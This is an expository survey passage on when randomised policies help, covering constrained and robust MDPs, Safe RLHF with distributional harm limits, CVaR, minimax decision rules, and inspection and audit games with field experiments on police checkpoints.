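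Ho and colleagues compared a planner for recursive limits with several planners for ordinary ones. They counted a violation whenever the expected cost already incurred exceeded the limit. In a larger cave problem, CGCP, one of the ordinary planners, violated the limit in 50% of trials and earned an average reward of 1.61, while the recursive planner had no violations and earned 1.03. In a task where a rover collects rock samples, CGCP violated the limit in 41% of trials and earned only slightly more than the recursive planner, 11.98 against 11.77. In a larger version of the same task, the recursive planner earned 6.61 against 10.78. Some of that gap may be due to the planner's 300-second time limit, since Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their method scales less well.

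Replanning is a poor substitute for a recursive limit. When CGCP recalculated its plan at every step of the simplified cave problem, it had no violations, but its reward fell from 12.00 to 6.12, compared with 10.00 for the recursive planner. CGCP had chosen its first move as part of a plan to take risks later, and after replanning it no longer took them.

### The price of a fixed policy

Ordinary constrained methods can produce a self-driving car that changes lanes at random, which is McMahan's opening example. Designers may prefer a deterministic policy because it is more predictable, but the best one can be much harder to find under a limit on expected harm. The linear programme finds the best randomised policy efficiently, whereas finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

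The difficulty resembles packing a rucksack under a weight limit. If a hiker could cut items into pieces, she would pack them in order of usefulness per kilogram and cut the last one to fit, which is like randomising in one state. If she has to keep them whole, she may have to compare a huge number of combinations.

McMahan's algorithm finds a deterministic policy that stays within the budget and earns at most ε less than the best deterministic policy. It does this by solving the inverse problem, minimising the cost of earning a given reward. At each step, the agent has a target for the reward it still has to earn, picks an action, and sets a new target for each possible next state. The algorithm rounds these targets to limit their number. Because it rounds rewards but keeps costs exact, the policy may earn slightly less than it could, but it never exceeds the budget.

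With S states, A actions, H steps and rewards of size at most r, the running time grows at most in proportion to

H⁷S⁵A r³/ε³

The algorithm's running time is polynomial, but doubling the number of steps can multiply it by 128. The algorithm can handle only one expected-cost, almost-sure or anytime constraint. For a chance constraint, or for two of the other kinds together, even finding a deterministic policy that satisfies the limits is NP-hard.

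Learning can also fail to settle when designers insist on a deterministic policy. In *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2021) want an explainable policy that limits the probability of failure from every state. In their example, an agent can go left, which is quicker but riskier, or right, and its chance of failure must not exceed 85%. Always going left fails about 89% of the time, and always going right about 59%. While the agent's policy is to go right, it calculates that going left once and then right would fail 82% of the time, so it switches to left. Its estimate for left then rises to 89%, so it switches back, and the cycle never ends. A randomised policy that goes left about 82% of the time would meet the limit exactly. Lee and colleagues keep the policy deterministic and use recursive constraints to prevent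 the oscillation.

In some problems, a deterministic policy can earn as much as the best randomised one while satisfying the same limits. Feinberg and colleagues show this, under certain conditions, for the atomless case, where no single state has a positive probability of being the first or the next one. A machine whose wear varies continuously is an example. The policy can use fine details of the state instead of a random draw. Suppose the agent choosing between A and B also sees a reading that is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and has nothing to do with harm. It can take A whenever the reading is below 0.2, which gives 5.2 points and a 2% chance of harm with no randomness in the policy. Anyone who sees the reading can predict the action and check it afterwards. But the agent still takes a 10% risk of harm one time in five, so the objection to average caps applies here too.

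Designers can also use randomness in training and remove it afterwards. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues, 2025) starts from a deterministic controller and adds noise so that the agent can explore. The noise is added either to every action or to the controller's settings at the start of each episode. The algorithm also keeps a penalty for each cost, which rises while that cost is over its limit. After training, the designers switch off the noise and deploy the deterministic controller.

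Montenegro and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this process approaches the best deterministic policy that satisfies the limits. The guarantee covers the final policy, and the method can handle several limits at once. They compared both kinds of noise with leading methods on constrained control tasks and found both effective, particularly after they switched the noise off.

The method suits tasks such as steering, where actions vary continuously and a small change in the action has a small effect. Removing a little noise changes rewards and costs only slightly, and the agent can often choose an intermediate action instead of mixing two extremes. With only A and B to choose from, the agent has no intermediate action, and replacing the 20% mixture with either action alone would lose reward or break the cap.

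### Aiming for a target instead of a maximum

Mixing can also bring an average to a chosen value. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) design agents that do not maximise anything, because they worry that an agent told to maximise a badly chosen score will take extreme or nonsensical actions. The user instead specifies an aspiration, which is a range of acceptable values for the expected totals of one or more quantities. For example, an agent might have to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any combination of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each.

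With a single quantity, the agent first picks an action freely. If that action would bring the expected total too high or too low, the agent mixes in a second action that errs in the other direction. Suppose the target is an expected 10 boxes of stock, the first action leads to 12 and the second to 7. Taking the first with probability 0.6 gives

0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 7 = 10

After the draw, the agent updates its aspiration to match the action it took and repeats the procedure at the next step. For d quantities, the agent needs at most d + 1 deterministic policies as reference points, because every achievable set of averages is a mixture of the averages that deterministic policies achieve. The method guarantees that the expected totals are within the aspiration if this is possible, the agent's model of the world is correct, and the agent never returns to an earlier state.

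An aspiration can also set limits on probabilities, for instance that a desired event should happen at least 90% of the time and an accident at most 1%. It leaves the agent some freedom, which designers can use for further safety criteria. Dima and colleagues suggest favouring actions similar to those of a trusted default policy and avoiding situations from which a malfunctioning agent could make the future very unpredictable. They advise against maximising these criteria, since that could bring back the original problem.

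As with average caps, the guarantee does not cover individual runs. In the stock example, the agent aims for either 12 boxes or 7 after its first draw, and never for 10. If both 12 and 7 are unacceptable, an average of 10 does not help. Dima and colleagues suggest choosing actions that keep the variance low. A wider aspiration also helps, because the agent has less need to offset its first choice.

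### Limiting the whole distribution of harm in language models

Language-model training already uses caps on average harm. In Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, developers use human preferences to train two models, one that scores how helpful an answer is and one that scores how harmful it is. They then train the language model to maximise helpfulness while keeping the average harm score below a limit. A model can meet this limit even if it gives a few very harmful answers, as long as enough of its other answers are harmless.

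*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares whole distributions of harm instead of averages. It ranks a model's answers from least to most harmful, does the same for a reference model, and compares the two rank by rank. The new model's harm is lower in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance if it is no higher at any rank and lower at some. Chittepu and colleagues train the model on a looser measure, which adds up the gaps at the ranks where the new model improves on the reference, and they require this sum to be at least 10. Developers can give extra weight to the most harmful answers, or count only the worst fraction of answers, which is known as conditional value at risk (CVaR).

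The looser measure does not guarantee dominance. It counts improvements but ignores ranks where the new model is worse, so large gains on fairly harmless answers could outweigh losses on the worst ones. Weighting the worst answers more heavily reduces this danger.

An agent can still gain from mixing actions when designers limit the worst outcomes. Suppose action A causes harm one time in ten, each harm scores 1, and the designers cap the average harm score in the worst tenth of cases at 0.2. The agent can take A one time in five, because harm then occurs in 2% of all cases, which is a fifth of the worst tenth. Chittepu and colleagues combine the harm scores of answers to all prompts into one distribution, so good behaviour on common prompts can still compensate for bad behaviour on rare ones.

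They tested the method on Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, and averaged the results over three training runs for each version. The second column below gives the proportion of answers that the cost model judged safe. For the last column, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini compared each model's answers with those of Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests not used in training. The remaining comparisons were ties.

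| Training method | Safe answers | Less harmful / more harmful than Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55% | 11.5% / 68.1% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – |
| All ranks weighted equally | 92% | 38.0% / 39.8% |
| One high rank only | 88% | 39.6% / 31.8% |
| Worst fraction only (CVaR) | 97% | 28.6% / 24.9% |
| Weight rising exponentially with harm | 96% | 28.0% / 19.9% |

The improvement over Safe RLHF is modest and depends on the weighting. Weighting all ranks equally brought no clear benefit, and the version that used only one high rank varied widely between runs. The CVaR version had the highest percentage of safe answers, but its answers were less helpful than those of Safe RLHF and had a higher average cost. The exponential version and a similar one, whose weights rose as a power of the rank, matched Safe RLHF on helpfulness and beat it on HarmBench by about 8 and 10 percentage points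 respectively. The percentages of safe answers probably overstate the safety of all the trained models, because the same cost model was used to train them and to score their answers.

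## Planning for the worst case

A limit on average harm is only useful if someone knows the average. The designers who capped harm at 2% knew that action A causes harm 10% of the time. Often, designers can only list the values such a figure might have. They can then judge a policy by its worst-case value, which is its expected result under the least favourable possibility on the list. By this measure, a mixture of two actions can be better than either of them.

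### Two remedies

Suppose a doctor has two remedies for an illness. One always cures it and the other never does, but she has no idea which is which, and the patient can take only one. A cure is worth 1 and a failure 0. If she always gives the same remedy, it may be the one that never works, so her policy has a worst-case value of 0. If she flips a fair coin to choose, the patient has a 1/2 chance of a cure whichever remedy works, so the worst-case value is 1/2.

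If she gives the first remedy with probability x, the chance of a cure is x if the first works and 1 − x if the second does. The worst-case value is therefore

min{x, 1 − x}

which is highest at x = 1/2. For each possible truth, the value is still an ordinary average of the two actions. But the truth that is worst for one remedy is best for the other, so a mixture never suffers both failures in full. This is the kind of exception that Icard's condition allows for, since two parts worth 0 make a mixture worth 1/2.

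The coin helps only because the doctor refuses to put probabilities on the two possibilities. If she thinks they are equally likely, each remedy has an expected value of 0.5 and the coin adds nothing. Partial knowledge can also make the coin useless. If she knows that the first remedy works for between 60% and 90% of patients and the second works for the rest, always giving the first guarantees an expected value of at least 0.6, while the coin gives 0.5.

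### Before or after the coin lands

Researchers often describe worst-case planning as a game against an imaginary adversary, called nature, who picks the model that is worst for the agent. The value of flipping a coin depends on when nature picks. If nature knows the doctor's probabilities but must pick before the coin lands, the coin is worth 1/2. If nature can pick afterwards, it always makes the chosen remedy the useless one, so no mixture is worth more than 0.

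*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that amounts to this. An action earns 100 if it succeeds and 50 if it fails. Action a fails with an unknown probability between 0.1 and 0.9, and action b succeeds with that same probability. If nature sets the probability after seeing the action, it can always make the chance of failure 0.9, so the agent expects 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 100 = 55. If nature has to set it without seeing the action, its best choice is 0.5, and the agent expects 75. To guarantee an expected 75, the agent has to choose between the actions by flipping a fair coin. If it always took action a, nature could predict this and choose 0.9.

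The usual convention is that nature's choice can depend on the policy but not on the actions drawn from it. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) states this explicitly. The convention suits many real problems. For example, a patient's illness is already there before the doctor flips a coin to choose a treatment. It does not suit problems where something can react to the draw, as a person watching the agent might.

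Often nature does not respond to the policy either. Abate and colleagues use the example of a drone in uncertain wind, which blows the same way whatever the drone's policy is. They conclude that planning only for the worst case can be too cautious. The imaginary adversary is then only a way to calculate a guarantee, and the drone's designers have to decide how much that guarantee matters to them.

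### Living with a single outcome

The patient takes one remedy, once. If the coin selects the first remedy, its worst-case value is 0, the same as if the doctor had chosen it without a coin. If she then re-evaluated her options, another flip would be worth 1/2 and the selected remedy 0, so she would keep flipping and never treat the patient. She gets the benefit of randomising only if she sticks to the result of the first flip.

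By flipping a coin, the doctor can truthfully promise in advance that the patient has a 1/2 chance of a cure, whichever remedy works. If she makes a fixed choice, she cannot promise any chance above 0. A hospital that has to answer for its procedures might value that promise. The patient has less reason to value it, because the coin carries no information about the illness and so gives nobody more reason to trust the remedy she receives than the other one.

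If the doctor has 100 patients and the same remedy works for all of them, a single coin flip for the whole group cures everyone or no one, while separate flips cure about 50. She can cure exactly 50 without randomising by giving the two remedies to alternate patients. But if the right remedy varies from patient to patient, alternating could give every patient the wrong one, whereas separate flips cure 50 on average whatever the pattern.

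Learning can be worth more than the coin. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes, analyses a repeated version of the problem, in which the agent sees the result of each attempt before making the next. Each attempt takes two steps, and a success earns 1. With γ = 0.9, the worst-case values are:

| Plan | Worst-case value |
|---|---|
| Always the same remedy | 0 |
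| A fair coin at every attempt | 2.37 |
| Start with the first remedy, then keep to whichever works | 3.84 |
| Flip a coin for the first attempt, then keep to whichever works | 4.29 |
| Know the right remedy from the start | 4.74 |

An agent that remembers the first result needs to flip the coin only once, and doing so raises what it can guarantee by 0.45. This assumes it can try again after a failed first attempt. If the first mistake were fatal, the agent would face the doctor's original problem.

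### Separate or shared uncertainty

A robust MDP is an MDP with a set of possible transition probabilities instead of a single known version. The agent looks for the policy π that achieves

max over π of (min over P of V(π, P))

where V(π, P) is the policy's expected discounted reward under model P, and P ranges over the whole set, called the uncertainty set. Designers can treat unknown rewards in the same way, and the argument for quantilizers also relies on a worst case, over costs that a score leaves out.

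The set usually comes from data. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) start from a record of past transitions and build a region that contains the true probabilities with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. They then find the policy with the highest worst-case value over that region. With at least that confidence, the policy's true expected reward is no lower than its worst-case value.

Whether the best policy randomises depends on how the uncertainty about different actions is linked. Suppose there are two remedies, and each works with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. In an (s,a)-rectangular set, the probabilities for each action in each state vary independently. Both remedies could have a 0.1 chance of working, so the worst-case value is 0.1 for either remedy and for any mixture of them. In an s-rectangular set, the probabilities still vary independently between states, but those for different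 actions in the same state can be linked. For example, if exactly one of the remedies suits each patient, the first works with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p. Always choosing the same remedy still has a worst-case value of 0.1, but choosing by a fair coin flip has a worst-case value of 0.5, because it works half the time whatever p is.

The averaging argument still works when the uncertainty about each action is separate, because all the actions can have their worst-case scores at once. But when the uncertainty is shared, the two remedies can't both have their worst scores together, because lowering one remedy's chance of working raises the other's.

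Sharing matters only if conditions that are bad for one action are good for another. Suppose both remedies work better in strong patients, the first is always more effective, and the doctor is unsure only about the patient's strength. The worst case for both remedies is then a weak patient, so she should always give the first. Goyal and Grand-Clément study a more general model in *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018), where a few underlying factors determine the transition probabilities in every state. If the factors vary independently, some deterministic policy is still optimal, because the worst version of each factor is the same for every action.

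### What the best policy looks like

Wiesemann and colleagues worked out which kinds of policy are sufficient for each kind of set of models. Their results, which Suilen and colleagues summarise, assume that the model is chosen once and then stays fixed. A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its models.

| Uncertainty | Convex set | Non-convex set |
|---|---|---|
| Separate for each action | Deterministic, memoryless | Deterministic, memoryless |
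| Shared within a state | Randomised, memoryless | Randomised, with memory |
| Linked across states | Randomised, with memory | Randomised, with memory |

These policies are always enough, but a particular problem may have a simpler solution. The repeated treatment problem shows why convexity matters. Suppose one of two remedies always works and the other never does. The set then contains two models, and an agent with memory can find out which is true. If the set is convex, it also contains every blend of the two, including a model in which each remedy works half the time. An agent has nothing to learn in that model, so no policy can guarantee more than the 2.37 from flipping a coin at every attempt.

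The result is consistent with the theorem for ordinary MDPs. In the model where each remedy works half the time, the remedies tie, so any choice between them is optimal, including flipping a coin. Grand-Clément proves that every convex s-rectangular set contains a least favourable model in which the best robust policy is also optimal in the ordinary sense. Some deterministic policy is equally good in that model, but if the agent adopted it, a different model would become the least favourable, and the policy would do worse there.

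If uncertainty is linked across states, the right choice in a state can depend on where the agent might have started. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, one unknown parameter affects two states. An agent that is certain to start in the second state should always take the first action there. If it is equally likely to start in either state, it should take that action only half the time. For general uncertainty sets with such links, even calculating a given policy's worst-case value is NP-hard.

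Grand-Clément shows that, with a convex s-rectangular set, the agent never has to mix more than d + 1 actions in any state, where d is the number of independent directions in which that state's probabilities can vary. With one unknown parameter, two actions are enough, however many are available. The exact probabilities can be irrational, and practical algorithms approximate them. For example, in a problem with two states, two actions and whole-number rewards, the best policy takes the first action with probability √3 − 1, or about 73%.

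If a model treats the uncertainty about each action separately, a deterministic policy is enough. But such a model allows every action to be at its worst simultaneously, which may be far too pessimistic. In *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026) instead set a budget for each state that limits the total amount by which the probabilities for all its actions can differ from their estimates. They note that sharing uncertainty across actions typically leads to better-performing policies when the set of possible probabilities comes from data.

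Planning with shared uncertainty used to take much more computing time. For an (s,a)-rectangular set, the agent can update its estimate of a state's value by scoring each action under its own worst case and taking the highest score. For an s-rectangular set, each update requires solving a small game between the agent and nature. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann split this game into a few simpler problems, each of which finds the smallest change to an action's probabilities that would bring the action's value below a given level. For some common types of set, their algorithms are several orders of magnitude faster than leading commercial software, and often only a logarithmic factor slower than the methods for ordinary MDPs.

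### Settling for a fixed policy

Some designers prefer a deterministic policy even if it guarantees less reward than a randomised one. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke, 2024) studies a model called Lightning Does Not Strike Twice, which limits how many parts of a problem can go wrong at once. In one example, choosing between two actions with equal probability guarantees an expected reward of 1/2, while the best deterministic policy guarantees 0. In other examples, the ratio between these guarantees can be arbitrarily large.

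They nevertheless look for deterministic policies, for practical reasons. Choosing medical treatments at random could create liability problems. A self-driving car that behaves differently in identical conditions is hard for pedestrians to predict, and safety certification may require behaviour that inspectors can reproduce. Engineers also find random behaviour harder to debug. Seeded randomness would help the inspectors and engineers, who could replay the draws, but a pedestrian still could not predict the car.

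As with caps on average harm, the best deterministic policy can be much harder to find than the best randomised one. If only the rewards are uncertain, the best randomised policy in this model is easy to compute, but finding the best deterministic one is NP-hard even for a two-step problem in which only one reward can fall. For that case, Wu and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that guarantees just under a fifth of the best deterministic policy's worst-case reward. They also prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of that reward for the general problem with uncertain rewards.

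Designers should also check whether the worst-case criterion distinguishes between policies. Abate and colleagues describe an agent that can take either of two actions to move from a worthless state to a rewarding one. The first action succeeds with an unknown probability between 0 and 0.5, and the second is twice as likely to succeed. In the worst case both probabilities are 0, so every policy ties, including choosing between the actions by coin flip. But always taking the second action is better in every other case. Abate and colleagues therefore add a second test, which rejects a policy if another does at least as well under every model and better under some. Their algorithm applies this test with little extra computation, and in this example it would replace the coin flip with always taking the second action.

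### The best and worst tails

An agent that knows all the probabilities may still care about more than the average outcome. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over one tail of a distribution, either the worst or the best. Whether randomising can help depends on which tail the agent wants to improve.

Suppose a safe action always earns 6, and a gamble earns 10 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing. An agent that considers only the best half of its outcomes values the safe action at 6 and the gamble at 5. If it gambles at random two times in three, it earns 10 in a sixth of all cases and 6 in a third, and these cases make up the best half, with an average of 7.33. The gamble's failures make up the other half, which the agent ignores. An agent that considers only the worst half values the safe action at 6 and both the gamble and this mixture at 0, so it always chooses the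 safe action.

The formulas for CVaR show that this is a general pattern. For a random reward ξ, the average of the best fraction 1 − α is

min over y of {y + E[max(ξ − y, 0)] / (1 − α)}

and the average of the worst fraction α is

max over y of {y − E[max(y − ξ, 0)] / α}

For any fixed y, each expression in braces is an expected value, so it changes linearly as the agent shifts probability from one action to another. The minimum of several straight lines can peak partway along, as min{x, 1 − x} does for the two remedies, but the maximum never rises above its higher end, so some fixed choice does at least as well as any mixture.

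Xia, Yu and Glynn (2023), in *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes*, measure the upper (best) tail of the reward at each step and average it over the long run. Their example is a manager who disregards rare disasters outside the firm's control and wants to maximise the average of the remaining outcomes. In some of these problems no memoryless deterministic policy is optimal, but there is always an optimal memoryless policy that randomises in at most one state, between two actions. They find it by solving two linear programmes.

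Their result does not apply to an agent trying to avoid disasters. Xia and colleagues point out that deterministic policies remain optimal in many risk-averse problems, although the agent may have to track the reward it has accumulated. Designers who want to improve the worst outcomes therefore cannot cite this theorem as a reason to randomise, though they might have another reason, such as a cap on harm.

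### Choosing between statistical rules

Statisticians have used worst-case reasoning since Abraham Wald's work in the mid-twentieth century. A decision rule specifies an action for each set of data that might arrive, and a minimax rule has the smallest possible worst-case expected loss. In *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems*, Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues (2025) consider someone who can choose at random from a fixed menu of rules. The exact minimax mixture of rules can be very hard to find, so they look for a mixture whose worst-case expected loss is within a small margin ε of the minimum.

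Their method, known as the Hedge algorithm, starts with equal weights on all the rules. In each round it finds the state of the world that is worst for the current mixture, then reduces each rule's weight according to the loss that rule would suffer there. After the last round, it averages the mixtures from all the rounds. If losses lie between 0 and M and there are I rules, the number of rounds needed is

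2M² ln(I) / ε²

rounded up. With losses between 0 and 1 and a margin of 0.05, ten rules need 1,843 rounds and a hundred rules need 3,685. Each round may still be slow, because the algorithm has to search all possible states of the world for the worst one.

Aradillas Fernández and colleagues apply the method to a policymaker who can test a new policy at only a few sites and wants to know whether it would work at others. Researchers often pick test sites at random, but giving every site the same chance usually does not come within the margin. The near-minimax probabilities depend on what the policymaker already knows about each site. If one site is the most similar to all the places where the policy might be used, the algorithm selects it almost every time.

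## Random inspection of people and systems that adapt

An inspector faces real adversaries, who can study her habits and break the rules when she is looking elsewhere, whereas the adversary in worst-case planning is imaginary and often does not react to the policy at all. Game theorists call the inspector's situation an inspection game, in which an inspector who cannot check everything faces an inspectee who gains from breaking a rule unseen. Researchers have applied such games to arms control, tax, fare evasion and pollution.

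### Why a known schedule fails

Suppose a clerk files 100 records a month and an inspector has time to check ten. If she checks every tenth record, he can safely falsify any of the other 90. A more complicated schedule works only until he figures it out, because any fixed list of ten leaves 90 records unchecked. If he knows the list, then in the worst case inspecting those ten is no better than not inspecting at all.

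*Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) gives a simple version of the game. In each cell, the inspectee's payoff comes first.

| | Inspect | Do not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Violate | −1, 1 | 2, −2 |
| Comply | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the inspector always inspects, the inspectee complies, and she would then rather not inspect. If she stops inspecting, he violates, and she would rather start again. No pair of fixed choices is stable, so both players randomise in the game's only equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy alone. She inspects with probability 2/3, which leaves him indifferent between violating and complying. He violates with probability 1/4, which leaves her indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting.

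### The odds that deter

Let g be the clerk's gain from an undetected violation, P the penalty if the inspector catches him, and q the probability that she checks the record. If complying earns him nothing, violating earns him on average

(1 − q)g − qP

This is zero or less when

q ≥ g/(g + P)

With g = 1 and P = 9, she has to check each record with a probability of at least 10%. Ten inspections for 100 records are therefore just enough, provided she draws the ten at random, with every record equally likely to be chosen. Falsifying a record then earns the clerk, on average, 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0. With nine inspections he would gain 0.1, and with eleven he would lose 0.1.

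Equal chances of inspection are not enough if the clerk can see part of the draw before he acts. Suppose the inspector picks one of ten equal blocks of consecutive records and checks that block as the clerk files it. Each record has a 10% chance of inspection, but once he sees where she starts, he knows which of the remaining records she won't check. She can avoid this by drawing the records to inspect after he has filed them all.

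The penalty also has to grow with the number of violations. If the clerk falsifies all 100 records, the inspector is certain to catch him. But if she imposes a single penalty of 9 and stops checking, he keeps the gains from the 90 unchecked records and comes out 81 ahead.

### Announcing the odds and hiding the draws

The inspector can make the 10% rate public and hide only which records the draw has selected. She can gain by commitment, which means fixing and announcing her policy, including its probabilities, before the inspectee acts.

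Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, analyses a game where an inspector spreads a limited number of inspections over a longer series of periods. The inspectee sees each visit and can count how many inspections remain. The game ends if the inspector catches a violation. Otherwise, the players face a shorter version of the same game in the next period. The game could model a series of thefts of nuclear material, in which the last theft completes the amount needed for a bomb.

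An inspector has one inspection to use over two days, and an inspectee wants to violate once, again with g = 1 and P = 9. If she inspects on day one, he can violate safely on day two. Otherwise, she will inspect on day two and he will comply that day. Let q be the probability that she inspects on day one. On average, violating on day one earns him (1 − q) − 9q, and waiting earns him q. These are equal when q = 1/11.

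Now suppose that a violation hurts the inspector even when she catches it, so that she loses 1 if it goes undetected and 0.5 if she detects it. In equilibrium, if she announces nothing, she inspects on day one with probability 1/11 and he violates that day with probability 2/3. If he violated less often, she would do better to save her inspection for later. Her expected loss is 2/3.

If she commits to the same 1/11, or very slightly more to break the tie, he complies on day one. He violates on day two only if she has already used her inspection, so her expected loss falls to 1/11. His expected gain is 1/11 whether or not she commits. Von Stengel proves that this pattern holds for any number of periods, inspections and intended violations. The inspector announces the odds she would have used anyway, and the inspectee complies as long as inspections remain. In 1966, Michael Maschler had found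 this for the case of a single violation.

The commitment has to be believable, because once the inspectee complies on day one, the inspector would rather save her inspection for later. Von Stengel suggests using a roulette wheel or another device with verifiable odds. The inspector could also compute her draws from a secret seed and disclose the seed afterwards.

Hiding past visits can matter as much as hiding future ones. Suppose there are ten days, one inspection and one intended violation. If the inspectee cannot see whether the inspector has come, a 10% chance of inspection each day is enough to deter him. If he can see her visits, von Stengel's formula gives a chance of 1/19 for each of the first nine days and 10/19 for the last, because the threat disappears once she has used her inspection. She inspects before the last day with probability 9/19, about 47%, and he then violates.

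Alternatively, the inspector can visit with a 10% chance each day, independently of earlier days, so that past visits don't help anyone predict future ones. Over 100 days, the number of inspections averages ten but will usually be between about four and sixteen, so the inspector needs enough staff for the busy periods. Von Stengel mentions a treaty that specifies an overall frequency of inspection, instead of a fixed number, as a possible extension of his model.

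In von Stengel's game, the inspector can also choose the best probability of inspecting without knowing how many violations she has missed, as long as the penalty stays proportional to the gain from the next violation. That probability depends on how many periods and inspections remain.

Commitment does not guarantee deterrence if the inspector profits from catching people. In the table above, she earns 1 for each violation she catches. If she announces inspection odds slightly above two in three, the inspectee complies and she loses about 0.67 on inspections, whereas slightly lower odds make him always violate and let her roughly break even. An inspector who lives off fines therefore has a reason to set the odds slightly too low to deter violations. Von Stengel avoids this problem by assuming that the inspector prefers compliance to a detected violation.

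### Choosing the penalty as well

Since the required probability of inspection is g/(g + P), a higher penalty can replace some inspections. If the clerk stood to lose 99 instead of 9, checking one record in a hundred would be enough. But high fines can also create a negative atmosphere and reduce productivity, as *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) notes in its example of a hospital that audits employees' access to patient records.

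Suppose each inspection of the clerk's records costs 1, and each unit of penalty costs the employer 1 in lost goodwill. Deterring him then costs

100/(1 + P) + P

The sum of the penalty P and the number of inspections is lowest at P = 9, where it is 19. A penalty of 4 would require 20 inspections and a penalty of 19 would require five, so both sums would be 24.

Blocki and colleagues model an auditor who can check only one of n targets. She announces the probability of checking each one and a penalty x between 0 and 1. The penalty reduces her own payoff by ax, where a is her loss per unit of severity. The adversary then attacks the target with the highest expected payoff for him. If the penalty is fixed, the auditor can find the best probabilities by linear programming. If she also chooses the penalty, the problem contains products of x and the probabilities, and her payoff can have several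 peaks as x changes, so a simple search may stop at the wrong one. Blocki and colleagues give an algorithm that gets as close as desired to the best solution in polynomial time.

They randomise only the choice of target and keep the penalty fixed, because penalties have to follow a consistent policy. They also argue that an audit rule, like a cryptographic algorithm, should provide security even when everyone knows how it works.

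### Auditing many people at once

Public agencies and banks audit large numbers of people, each of whom knows something the auditor doesn't. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) uses the example of Supplemental Security Income. This US benefit is open only to people who claim less than $2,000 in countable assets, and the agency can't check every claim.

In Das and colleagues' model, each applicant has a true type and reports a type, which may be false. Higher reported types receive larger payments. The agency commits to a probability of auditing each reported type, pays a cost for each audit, and collects a penalty from anyone it catches misreporting. The applicants then settle on an equilibrium. If there are several, the researchers assume the one worst for the agency, so that its guarantee does not depend on applicants choosing honesty when lying would pay the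 same.

Suppose half the applicants are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to a payment of 2, and the penalty for falsely claiming 2 is 4. If the probability of an audit is p, someone entitled to 1 gets 2 − 4p on average by claiming 2, which is less than the honest payment of 1 when p exceeds 1/4. The deterrence formula gives the same threshold. A successful lie gains the applicant 1, and a detected lie leaves them with −2 instead of 1, a loss of 3, so the threshold is 1/(1 + 3).

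This example has no exactly optimal policy. At p = 1/4 applicants are indifferent, and in the worst equilibrium they all claim 2, which leaves the agency with 0.25 per applicant. For any p above 1/4 they are honest, and the agency's payoff rises towards 1.875 as p falls towards 1/4, so a p closer to 1/4 would always be better. In practice the agency can set p slightly above 1/4.

The computation is easy here, although finding a leader's best commitment can be hard in general, even with only two followers. Das and colleagues prove that everyone whose true type is below some threshold misreports and everyone above it is honest, so they need to compare only a limited number of candidate policies. With m types, their algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy in time proportional to m², about as long as it takes to read the input. If the mix of applicants is unknown and changes from round to round,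 a learning version does almost as well on average over many rounds as the best single policy chosen in hindsight.

A fixed budget of audits adds a further difficulty, because each additional liar lowers every claimant's chance of being audited. With 100 applicants in the example, the agency needs capacity for more than 25 audits. Otherwise everyone can claim 2, and each claimant's chance of an audit is too low to deter lying. With enough capacity, the agency can threaten to use all of it if too many people claim 2, which keeps everyone honest. Only 50 people then claim 2, and the agency needs to audit only about 13 of them. Much of its capacity goes unused, but cutting the unused part could lead people to lie again.

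Das and colleagues also ran simulations with parameters they chose. When most applicants were entitled to the highest payment, the best policy was to let everyone claim it, because deterring the few liars would have cost more than it saved. Raising the penalty reduced the number of audits needed. The agency audited more aggressively under a policy designed for its own benefit than under one designed for the total welfare of agency and applicants. The simulated applicants respond perfectly to the announced odds of an audit, and every audit reveals the truth, so the results do not show how real applicants would behave. Das and colleagues leave fallible audits to future work.

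### Drunk drivers and illegal fish

Two field experiments compared predictable and unpredictable enforcement on people who could adapt to it. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2024), in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, worked with the police in the Indian state of Rajasthan, where checks for drunk driving had been extremely rare. Police chiefs picked the three best roads in their area for catching drunk drivers. Police stations were then randomly assigned to hold evening checkpoints only on the best road, to rotate them at random among the three, or to run no campaign, as a control group. The experiment covered 223 stations, including those in the pilot.

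In areas with rotating checkpoints, night-time accidents fell by 35% and night-time deaths by 36% over the campaign and the 90 days after it. Fixed checkpoints had much smaller effects, which were not statistically significant. The evidence that rotating checkpoints work better than fixed ones is stronger for accidents than for deaths, where the difference could be due to chance.

Roadside data suggest why. When police held checks more often at fixed checkpoints, they caught fewer drunk drivers per night. This did not happen at rotating checkpoints. Accidents did not clearly fall in the fixed areas, so many drivers had probably just changed route. But rotation also put police on three roads instead of one, so the experiment does not separate the effect of surprise from that of wider coverage.

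Rotating checkpoints is not always the best plan, either. Banerjee and colleagues fitted a model of how drivers learn and used it to simulate other campaigns. In these simulations, the best campaign for drivers who already had accurate beliefs about police strategy lasted 20 days and held 90% of its checkpoints on the most popular road.

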